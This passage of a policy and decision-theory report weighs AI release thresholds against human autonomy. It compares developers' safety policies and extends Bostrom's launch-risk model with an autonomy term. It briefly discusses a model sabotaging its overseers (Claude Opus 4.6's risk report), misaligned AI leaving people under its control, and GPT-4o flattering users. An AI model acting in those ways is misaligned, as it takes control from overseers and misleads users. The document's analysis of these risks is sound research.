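- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could make it possible to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

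Developers also have to look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

The last two risks on the list, manipulation and loss of control, concern autonomy, but both are defined narrowly. An assistant that manipulated one person would not count as a systemic risk, though a million such cases might. Gradual disempowerment does not fit the definition of loss of control well, because people may know how to shut down AI systems that they can no longer do without.

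A developer decides whether a risk is acceptable by setting risk levels in advance, based mainly on what the model can do. It then tests the model, allows a safety margin, and may release the model only if it judges every risk acceptable. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards, restrict the release or withdraw the model. The procedure does not tell developers to weigh benefits against risks, so the prospect that a model would cure more diseases does not raise the limit on its ability to manipulate voters.

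This works much like a constraint with a fixed level of risk, and it has the same weakness. A developer that expects its model to do enormous good may set the levels generously, so the expected benefits influence the decision without appearing in the published reasoning. Outsiders could more easily criticise an explicit comparison.

### Developers' release policies

AI companies also publish their own policies on when a model is too dangerous to release. The table compares four of these policies and gives the date of each version, because companies revise them often.

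| Company and version | Harms that trigger limits | Are benefits weighed? | Manipulation or autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Catastrophic risks, including novel chemical and biological weapons and AI that greatly speeds up AI research | Yes, as an overall aim | No separate threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Not in the main test, which asks whether safeguards are sufficient | Persuasion dropped from the list |
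| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misaligned models | Not in the thresholds, but Google's general AI principles weigh them | Manipulation has its own threshold |
| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Neither |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its introduction adds a broader aim, that the benefits of the company's models should exceed their costs for the world at large. Effects on autonomy could count as benefits or costs under this aim, since neither has to be a matter of welfare. But the policy's thresholds concern what models can do. One, for example, is reached if AI compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

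Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, presenting the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). It now publishes reports that quantify risk across its deployed models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes these reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. A later revision lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, ask for outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers could in principle examine how a model affects people's control over their lives, but the policy sets no threshold for this.

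OpenAI's policy is designed to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model left people alive and prosperous but without any say in how they were governed, that loss would not count as severe harm. The experts' severity scale, by contrast, included democratic collapse. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe until 2025, when it removed persuasion from the policy and said it would deal with the problem through its usage policies and its rules for model behaviour.

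Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction a few months later. Its manipulation threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. But the result has to be harm on a severe scale, so manipulation counts mainly because of its consequences. Of the four companies, only Google DeepMind has a separate threshold for manipulation, and none has one for a gradual loss of self-government.

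These omissions have a reasonable defence. A company can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a virus, and hold the model back if it does, but it can't test before release whether a society that uses the model for ten years will still govern itself. One company's decision to wait may also make little difference if its competitors don't. This explains why autonomy has no threshold, but it is a weaker reason to leave autonomy out of a statement about whether a model's benefits outweigh its harms.

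### Rules for how models behave

Autonomy is much more prominent in the rules that companies write for their models' behaviour. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to avoid manipulating them or encouraging dependence that they would not endorse on reflection. Some provisions concern collective self-government, including a rule that Claude must never help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, whatever the argument or benefit.

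In a September 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets rules for how its models behave, OpenAI similarly committed not to let its models be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. These constraints resemble those that critics of domination want, but OpenAI's framework for deciding what to release contains nothing comparable.

Behaviour rules apply to one conversation or task at a time, so they may not address the combined effect of many acceptable conversations. Suppose 10,000 managers each ask an assistant how to automate their accounts department. The assistant respects each manager's autonomy by explaining the options honestly and leaving the decision to them, but the accountants still lose most of their bargaining power. Refusing to help the managers would not be a sensible solution. If this is a problem, it is one for governments, or for a company deciding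 how quickly to release more capable models.

Breaking a behaviour rule can sometimes stop a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. The company withdrew the update within days. It later said it would block future launches over such problems based on rough indicators or testers' impressions, even when it couldn't measure the problems perfectly. Order 13563 similarly allows US agencies to discuss dignity without quantifying it, but OpenAI committed itself to acting on unquantified concerns.

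### The release of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before it rewrote its policy. Under the old version, one important question was whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If it could, Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

The company judged that the model had not reached this threshold, but admitted that it was becoming hard to be confident of this and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5.

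This reasoning addresses part of what critics of domination care about. A model that sabotages its overseers' work takes control away from people and endangers their lives, so a lower risk of sabotage is good on almost any view of why autonomy matters. Because of doubt about the threshold, the company also did more than its rules required, which is a good way to treat a risk it can't measure well.

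But the explanation concerns only what might happen if the model turned against the people in charge of it. It contains no estimate of the model's benefits, even though the policy that replaced the old one two weeks later aims for benefits to exceed costs. It also leaves out how the model might affect users if it worked as intended, such as whether they would come to rely on it for decisions they used to make themselves. The documentation Anthropic published with the model does report tests for flattery and for encouraging users' delusions, but those results describe the model's character, and no threshold in the release policy depended on them.

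Anthropic's researchers have estimated how often conversations with Claude show severe signs of lost autonomy. The company could run the same analysis on a small trial of each new model, publish the rate next to the previous model's, and say in advance how large an increase would delay the release.

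## How an autonomy term changes the acceptable risk

To decide in advance how much loss of autonomy would justify delaying a release, a company needs some idea of what autonomy is worth compared with lives and health. Bostrom's now-or-never model makes it easy to test different estimates because it reduces the decision to a few quantities.

### Adding autonomy to the life-year model

In that model a year of life is worth its quality, $q$. An evaluator who also values autonomy can count each year as $q + \lambda a$, where $a$ is the level of autonomy in that year and $\lambda$ is the autonomy weight. Let $L_0$ be the years people have left without superintelligence, $L_1$ the years they have after a successful launch, and $x$ the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching is better when

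$$(1-x)(q_1+\lambda a_1)L_1 > (q_0+\lambda a_0)L_0$$

which gives a deployment threshold of

$$x^* = 1-\frac{(q_0+\lambda a_0)L_0}{(q_1+\lambda a_1)L_1}$$

When $\lambda = 0$, this is Bostrom's own condition. This report added the extension, and all the numbers used in it are illustrative. Nobody has measured $\lambda$, and the scale for $a$ is arbitrary, with 1 for today's average level of autonomy and 0 for none. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers in his model, and that advice applies even more strongly to the numbers here.

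Suppose quality of life stays at 1 and a successful launch lowers autonomy from 1 to 0, as an extreme version of the arranged future would.

| Autonomy weight ($\lambda$) | Threshold if AI extends 40 years to 60 | Threshold if AI extends 40 years to 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 17% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 96% |
| 1 | Never launch | 94% |
| 10 | Never launch | 69% |
| 34 | Never launch | 0% |

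At $\lambda = 0.5$, a self-governed year is worth 1.5 arranged years, so the 40 years people already have are worth 60 arranged years. The smaller life extension offers only 60 arranged years, so no risk is worth taking for it. But 60 is far less than 1,400, the number of arranged years the launch offers in the larger case. To turn down 1,400 arranged years, a person would have to value each self-governed year at 35 arranged years, which means a $\lambda$ of 34.

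People in the quiz experiment gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control. If they would give up the same share of their lives, which is doubtful, $\lambda$ would be between 0.09 and 0.18. The threshold for the smaller life extension would then fall from 33% to between 22% and 28%, while the threshold for the larger one would stay at about 97%.

The same arithmetic works for any model that counts only welfare. If its threshold is $x_0$, a total loss of autonomy rules out deployment once $\lambda$ reaches $x_0/(1-x_0)$.

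| Model | Threshold counting only welfare | Weight that rules out deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1,400 years | 97% | 34 |
| Growiec and Prettner, $\theta = 1$ | 45% | 0.8 |
| Bostrom, 60 years | 33% | 0.5 |
| Growiec and Prettner, $\theta = 1.5$ | 0.28% | 0.003 |
| Growiec and Prettner, $\theta = 2$ | 0.001% | 0.00001 |

In the growth models, $\lambda$ is the value of self-government as a fraction of all the welfare people would have without an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner already conclude that a planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI if the extinction risk can't be eliminated. At $\theta = 1.5$, further growth adds so little welfare that someone with a $\lambda$ of even 0.3% would refuse a perfectly safe takeover.

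### When autonomy survives or grows

Few launches would leave people with no autonomy. If half of it remains, $\lambda$ has to reach 2 to rule out the smaller life extension. If more than two-thirds remains, no weight is large enough, because 60 years at two-thirds of today's autonomy contain as much autonomy as 40 years at the full level. With 1,400 years of life, no weight is large enough even if only 3% remains. This implausible result again comes from multiplying autonomy by years.

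An autonomy term can also raise the threshold. Suppose AI medicine extends life to 60 years and frees so many people from illness and poverty that average autonomy rises to 1.5. At $\lambda = 1$, the threshold is $1 - 80/150$, or 47%, compared with 33% when only welfare counts. The threshold can't rise above 56% in this case, however large $\lambda$ is, but when autonomy is lost, a large enough $\lambda$ can reduce it to zero.

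The autonomy term raises the acceptable risk only if autonomy grows by a larger proportion than quality of life does. If quality of life doubles while autonomy rises by only half, the threshold is 67% without the term and 62% with it at $\lambda = 1$. The threshold falls even though both improve, because the term gives weight to the one that improves less.

### Survival without self-government

The analysis so far assumes that a launch leads either to a known future or to extinction. A third possibility is that people survive and live longer but permanently lose control over their own affairs. Growiec and Prettner include such outcomes in their definition of existential risk, which covers survivors irreversibly locked in a drastically inferior state. The thresholds above, however, concern only extinction.

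Let $s$ be the probability that people get their longer lives but have no autonomy, and suppose that in the good outcome autonomy stays at today's level. With quality still at 1, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is

$$x^* = 1-\frac{L_0}{L_1}-s\,\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With 60-year lives, $\lambda = 1$ and a 30% chance $s$ of survival without self-government, the acceptable extinction risk falls from 33% to 18%. At that weight, losing self-government is half as bad as dying, so each percentage point of $s$ lowers the acceptable risk by half a point. At $\lambda = 0.25$, each would lower it by a fifth of a point.

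With 1,400-year lives, the third outcome makes almost no difference. Even if the launch had a 30% chance of leaving people without self-government, a 70% chance of killing them, and no chance of going well, people would get an average of 420 arranged years, compared with the 80 that their current 40 years are worth at $\lambda = 1$.

The third outcome matters most for claims about misaligned AI, which might not kill everyone. Bostrom notes that the tolerable probability of misalignment could therefore be higher than his tolerable probability of extinction, plausibly as high as 100% on his assumptions. Suppose AI extends life to 60 years, and half of all misaligned systems would kill everyone while the other half would let people live those 60 years under AI control. An evaluator who counts only life-years would accept a 67% chance of misalignment, compared with 33% if every misaligned system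 killed everyone. An evaluator with $\lambda = 1$ would accept only 44%.

Estimating $s$ is difficult. One expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of agency within five years at 10%, or 5% if governments and companies take cheap precautions. Using these figures for $s$, with 60-year lives and $\lambda = 1$, would lower the acceptable extinction risk to 28% and 31% respectively. But they are one person's estimates, and they cover catastrophes that might be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI system could gain a lot of influence without surpassing people at everything, but they think anyone who claims a loss would be permanent must show a credible way it could happen, taking account of safeguards and people's chances to recover. By that standard, nobody has yet justified a particular value of $s$.

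### Self-government that outlasts the people who have it

The formula also assumes that autonomy belongs to individuals and ends when they die. Collective self-government might instead have a value that doesn't grow with anyone's life-years.

Suppose self-government has a fixed value, counted once, equal to 12.5 years of life for each person now alive. If a launch would extend remaining life to 60 years and preserve self-government, including that value lowers the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 33% to 28%. The acceptable risk falls because people would lose self-government if they went extinct but would gain no more of it if the launch succeeded.

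The effect is much larger if an evaluator counts every year of human self-government, including years after everyone now alive has died. Suppose that without a launch humanity would govern itself for another 1,400 years, and that each such year is worth 0.31 years of life per living person. Not launching is then worth 40 years of life plus the equivalent of 434 more in self-government. The acceptable risk for a launch that ends self-government but gives everyone 1,400 years of life falls from 97% to 66%. A weight of 0.97 is enough to rule out the launch, compared with 34 when only the autonomy of existing people counted.

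But it is strange to count the self-government of people born 500 years from now and ignore their welfare. If their welfare counts as well, and the population is the same size either way, not launching also produces 1,400 years of life, lived by successive generations. Extending the lives of people now alive is then not enough by itself to justify any risk of extinction. Much of the apparent weight of collective self-government in this calculation comes from counting future people at all.

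A minimum level of autonomy has a more abrupt effect. With 1,400-year lives, $\lambda = 0.5$ and a minimum of 0.3, the threshold is 96% if the launch leaves autonomy at 0.31 and zero if it leaves autonomy at 0.29. No existing measure of autonomy is precise enough to distinguish these two levels.

An evaluator could require average autonomy across all possible outcomes, with extinction counted as zero, to meet the minimum of 0.3. If a successful launch would leave autonomy at 0.5, it would need at least a 60% chance of success. The highest acceptable extinction risk would therefore be 40%, even if people lived for 14,000 years.

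A strict constraint does not depend on $L_1$ or $\lambda$. Consider a launch with a 0.5% risk of extinction and a 2% risk of ending self-government. With 60-year lives and $\lambda = 1$, the two risks together count as a 1.5% risk of extinction, well below the 33% limit. A constraint that forbids any launch with more than a 1% chance of ending self-government still rules it out.

### Why irreversibility favours waiting

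A government can accept the risk of trying an AI system if it can switch the system off should it turn out to erode self-government. Otherwise, waiting has extra value, because the government may learn something that would have changed its decision to deploy.

Suppose a successful launch would extend life to 60 years and is equally likely to preserve or end self-government. At $\lambda = 1$, a self-governed year counts as 2 units and an arranged year as 1. Launching now is worth 90 units on average, and never launching is worth 80. If a year of research would reveal whether a launch would preserve self-government, the government could launch if it would, yielding 120 units, and refuse if it wouldn't, yielding 80, for an average of 100. About 0.75% of people would die during the year, but even if each lost 120 units, the delay would reduce the average by less than 1 unit per person.

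With 1,400-year lives, the same research is useless, because an arranged future is then worth 1,400 units and the government would launch whatever it learned. Each person would lose 16 units to the delay. Research could still justify a year's delay if it made people more likely to keep self-government. Each extra percentage point of that probability is worth 14 units, so raising it from 50% to just over 51% would outweigh the loss. When AI offers very long lives, autonomy therefore has little effect on whether to launch but a large effect on how much work to do first.

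Some dangers won't become visible however long people wait. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, which delays the benefits, from learning by doing, which may irreversibly expand a dangerous technology. They prove that a regulator who doesn't know what a company will learn or how far its interests differ from the public's gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit. This limit caps how far the technology can expand in each period, which keeps open the option of stopping later, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in.

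A country could follow such a policy by letting AI systems decide cases in a few courts each year and checking whether people can still win appeals. This is a better way to check whether self-government survives than laboratory testing. In a version of Bostrom's model where developers run safety tests before launch, they can identify a clearly terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Tests of whether a society will still govern itself after a decade of using a system would probably be much weaker. The speed limit works only if somebody can enforce it.

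The length of a useful delay depends on how quickly safety research progresses. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who promises both to keep the risk of an irreversible loss of human control below roughly 1% a month and to delay development by no more than a year. In a scenario based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the most advanced system would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without further safety work, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power, so they need at least 17 months. Development can take at most 30 months, so if research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, the regulator has to break one of the promises.

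An evaluator who assigns a weight to autonomy would weigh a little more risk against a little more delay. Fixed limits on risk and delay are easier for outsiders to check, but they give no guidance when both cannot be met.

### When waiting costs autonomy

Delay has drawbacks even for someone who values autonomy. A woman whose illness keeps her in bed may have an autonomy level of 0.3. If AI medicine would raise it to 1, she loses 0.7 units of autonomy, as well as her health, for every year of delay. People who die waiting lose all the autonomy they would have had.

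A pause on new systems also leaves the old ones running. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of having a model in use, and a pause stops only the danger of advancing. Dependence could also keep growing during a pause. If a ministry already relies on AI systems to draft its laws, its staff may continue to lose the ability to draft them themselves.

The controls needed to enforce a pause would do further harm. Suppose a government monitors computers so closely for ten years that everyone's autonomy falls from 1 to 0.9. At $\lambda = 1$, each person loses the equivalent of one year of life. If there is also a 5% chance that the controls become permanent and end autonomy for the 30 years people have left after the pause, each person loses another year and a half in expectation. If AI would extend life to 60 years, the pause would have to lower the risk of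 extinction by about two percentage points just to offset these losses.

The risks of a pause depend largely on who pauses. Bostrom thinks they are smallest when a leading developer pauses on its own while it is ahead, since this requires no new enforcement agency and ends once a competitor catches up. A national moratorium with a military exemption could move AI work to places with less democratic oversight and make a coup more likely. Strict enforcement of a global ban would carry some risk of a totalitarian regime, while lax enforcement would leave development to the least cooperative states.

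Competition can remove the value of waiting. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, where the winner dominates the loser and a disaster would ruin both. The chance of a serious mistake is normally a reason to delay an irreversible investment. But a country that waits still suffers if its rival causes the disaster, and it loses its sovereignty if the rival succeeds. Because the harm from a disaster is the same whether the country races or waits, it cancels out of the decision, and even an enormous harm doesn't deter the country from racing.

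This argument depends on strong assumptions. If racing makes disaster more likely than letting the rival go first, the harm from disaster no longer cancels out when the two choices are compared. Tan also discusses earlier work in which rivals who choose before the race starts can settle on mutual restraint. Among other remedies, Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. If the loser could count on keeping its own government as well as some of the wealth, waiting would no longer mean giving up self-government.

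### Uncertainty about the weight

People disagree about $\lambda$, and a careful evaluator may be unsure of her own. If she averages the possible values, weighted by their probability, an unlikely one can decide the result. Suppose the launch would extend life to 60 years and end autonomy, and she gives a 90% chance to $\lambda$ being 0.1 and a 10% chance to its being 10. Her average is 1.09, more than double the 0.5 needed to rule out the launch. She would refuse it at any risk, although she is 90% confident that a risk of up to 27% is acceptable.

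*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes this as a general weakness of averaging over moral theories. A theory with very high stakes can control the decision even if the evaluator thinks it is almost certainly false. If people lived 1,400 years, a 1% chance that $\lambda$ is 3,400 would be enough to rule out the launch.

The average also depends on the units. The evaluator could ask how much autonomy a unit of welfare is worth, which is 10 units on the view she favours and 0.1 on the other. The average of these is 9.01, equivalent to a $\lambda$ of 0.11, and the launch is now acceptable up to a risk of 26%, even though her beliefs haven't changed. The first calculation assumes that a unit of welfare matters equally on both views, and the second assumes that a unit of autonomy does. There is no agreed way to choose between them.

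One alternative is the moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) presented as a metaphor and Newberry and Ord developed. Each moral view sends delegates in proportion to how likely the evaluator thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to compromise. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

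Suppose 60 delegates care only about life-years and 40 care only about self-government. A full launch would give people 60 years and end self-government, a limited launch would give them 55 years and preserve most of it, and no launch would leave them with 40 years. If each group votes for its favourite, there is a 60% chance of a full launch and a 40% chance of no launch, for an average of 52 years. The life-year delegates would therefore prefer the limited launch, which gives 55. The other delegates would prefer it too, provided that it preserves enough self-government.

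*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) applies a formula from the mathematician John Nash to similar bargains. It picks the option with the largest product of each side's gains over what it would get without a deal. Suppose the self-government delegates score the full launch at 0, the limited one at 8 and no launch at 10, and expect 4 without a deal. The limited launch then gains them 4 points and gains the life-year delegates 3 years. The product is 12, and no other option makes both sides better off. If the self-government delegates multiplied all their scores by 1,000, the product would be 12,000 and the limited launch would still win, whereas an evaluator who averaged the scores would switch from the limited launch to no launch.

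Bargaining works less well when no compromise exists. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery weighted by the evaluator's confidence in each view, or simply choosing the option most likely to win that lottery. One of them finds the lottery plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". A lottery seems reckless for an irreversible launch. Choosing the most likely winner avoids this problem, but then a 40% chance that the launch is a terrible wrong has no effect on the decision.

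The result can also depend on which decisions the delegates take together. If they vote separately on AI in hospitals and AI in courts, the 60 life-year delegates may win both times. If they vote on both at once, the life-year delegates can concede on courts, which matter little to them, in return for getting their way on hospitals. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, consider it an open question whether bargaining is better than the best version of averaging. Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament can prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. They think some defect of this kind is almost unavoidable for any method that keeps extreme views from taking over.

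A parliament seems more useful than an average here, mainly because it leads evaluators to consider limited launches. An evaluator who compares only a full launch with no launch can spend a long time refining $\lambda$ and never consider an option that is acceptable on most views.

### The inputs that matter most

With $\lambda = 0.25$, a launch that extends life from 40 years to 60 and ends autonomy has a risk threshold of 17%. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this threshold.

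| Change | New threshold |
|---|---|
| $\lambda$ doubles to 0.5 | 0% |
| $\lambda$ halves to 0.125 | 25% |
| Half of people's autonomy survives | 26% |
| All of it survives | 33% |
| AI extends life to 100 years | 50% |
| The quality of life doubles | 58% |
| AI has a 10% chance of extending life to 1,400 years, and otherwise extends it to 60 | 74% |

The weight needed to rule out a launch that ends autonomy depends most on the chance of radical life extension. If AI would otherwise not lengthen life at all, each percentage point of that chance adds 0.34 to the weight. Two people who put the chance at 1% and 10% need weights of 0.34 and 3.4, so a disagreement about medicine can easily be mistaken for one about the value of freedom. If AI would mainly bring a few extra years of life, or wealth to people who already have plenty, a modest $\lambda$ can be enough to rule out such a launch.

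These numbers matter to someone who accepts a strict constraint only as estimates of how likely a violation is. For everyone else, the amount of autonomy that survives deserves more attention than its effect on the threshold suggests, because developers and governments can influence it. With 1,400-year lives and $\lambda = 1$, preserving half of people's autonomy would barely change the threshold, but it would be worth as much to each person as 700 more years of arranged life.
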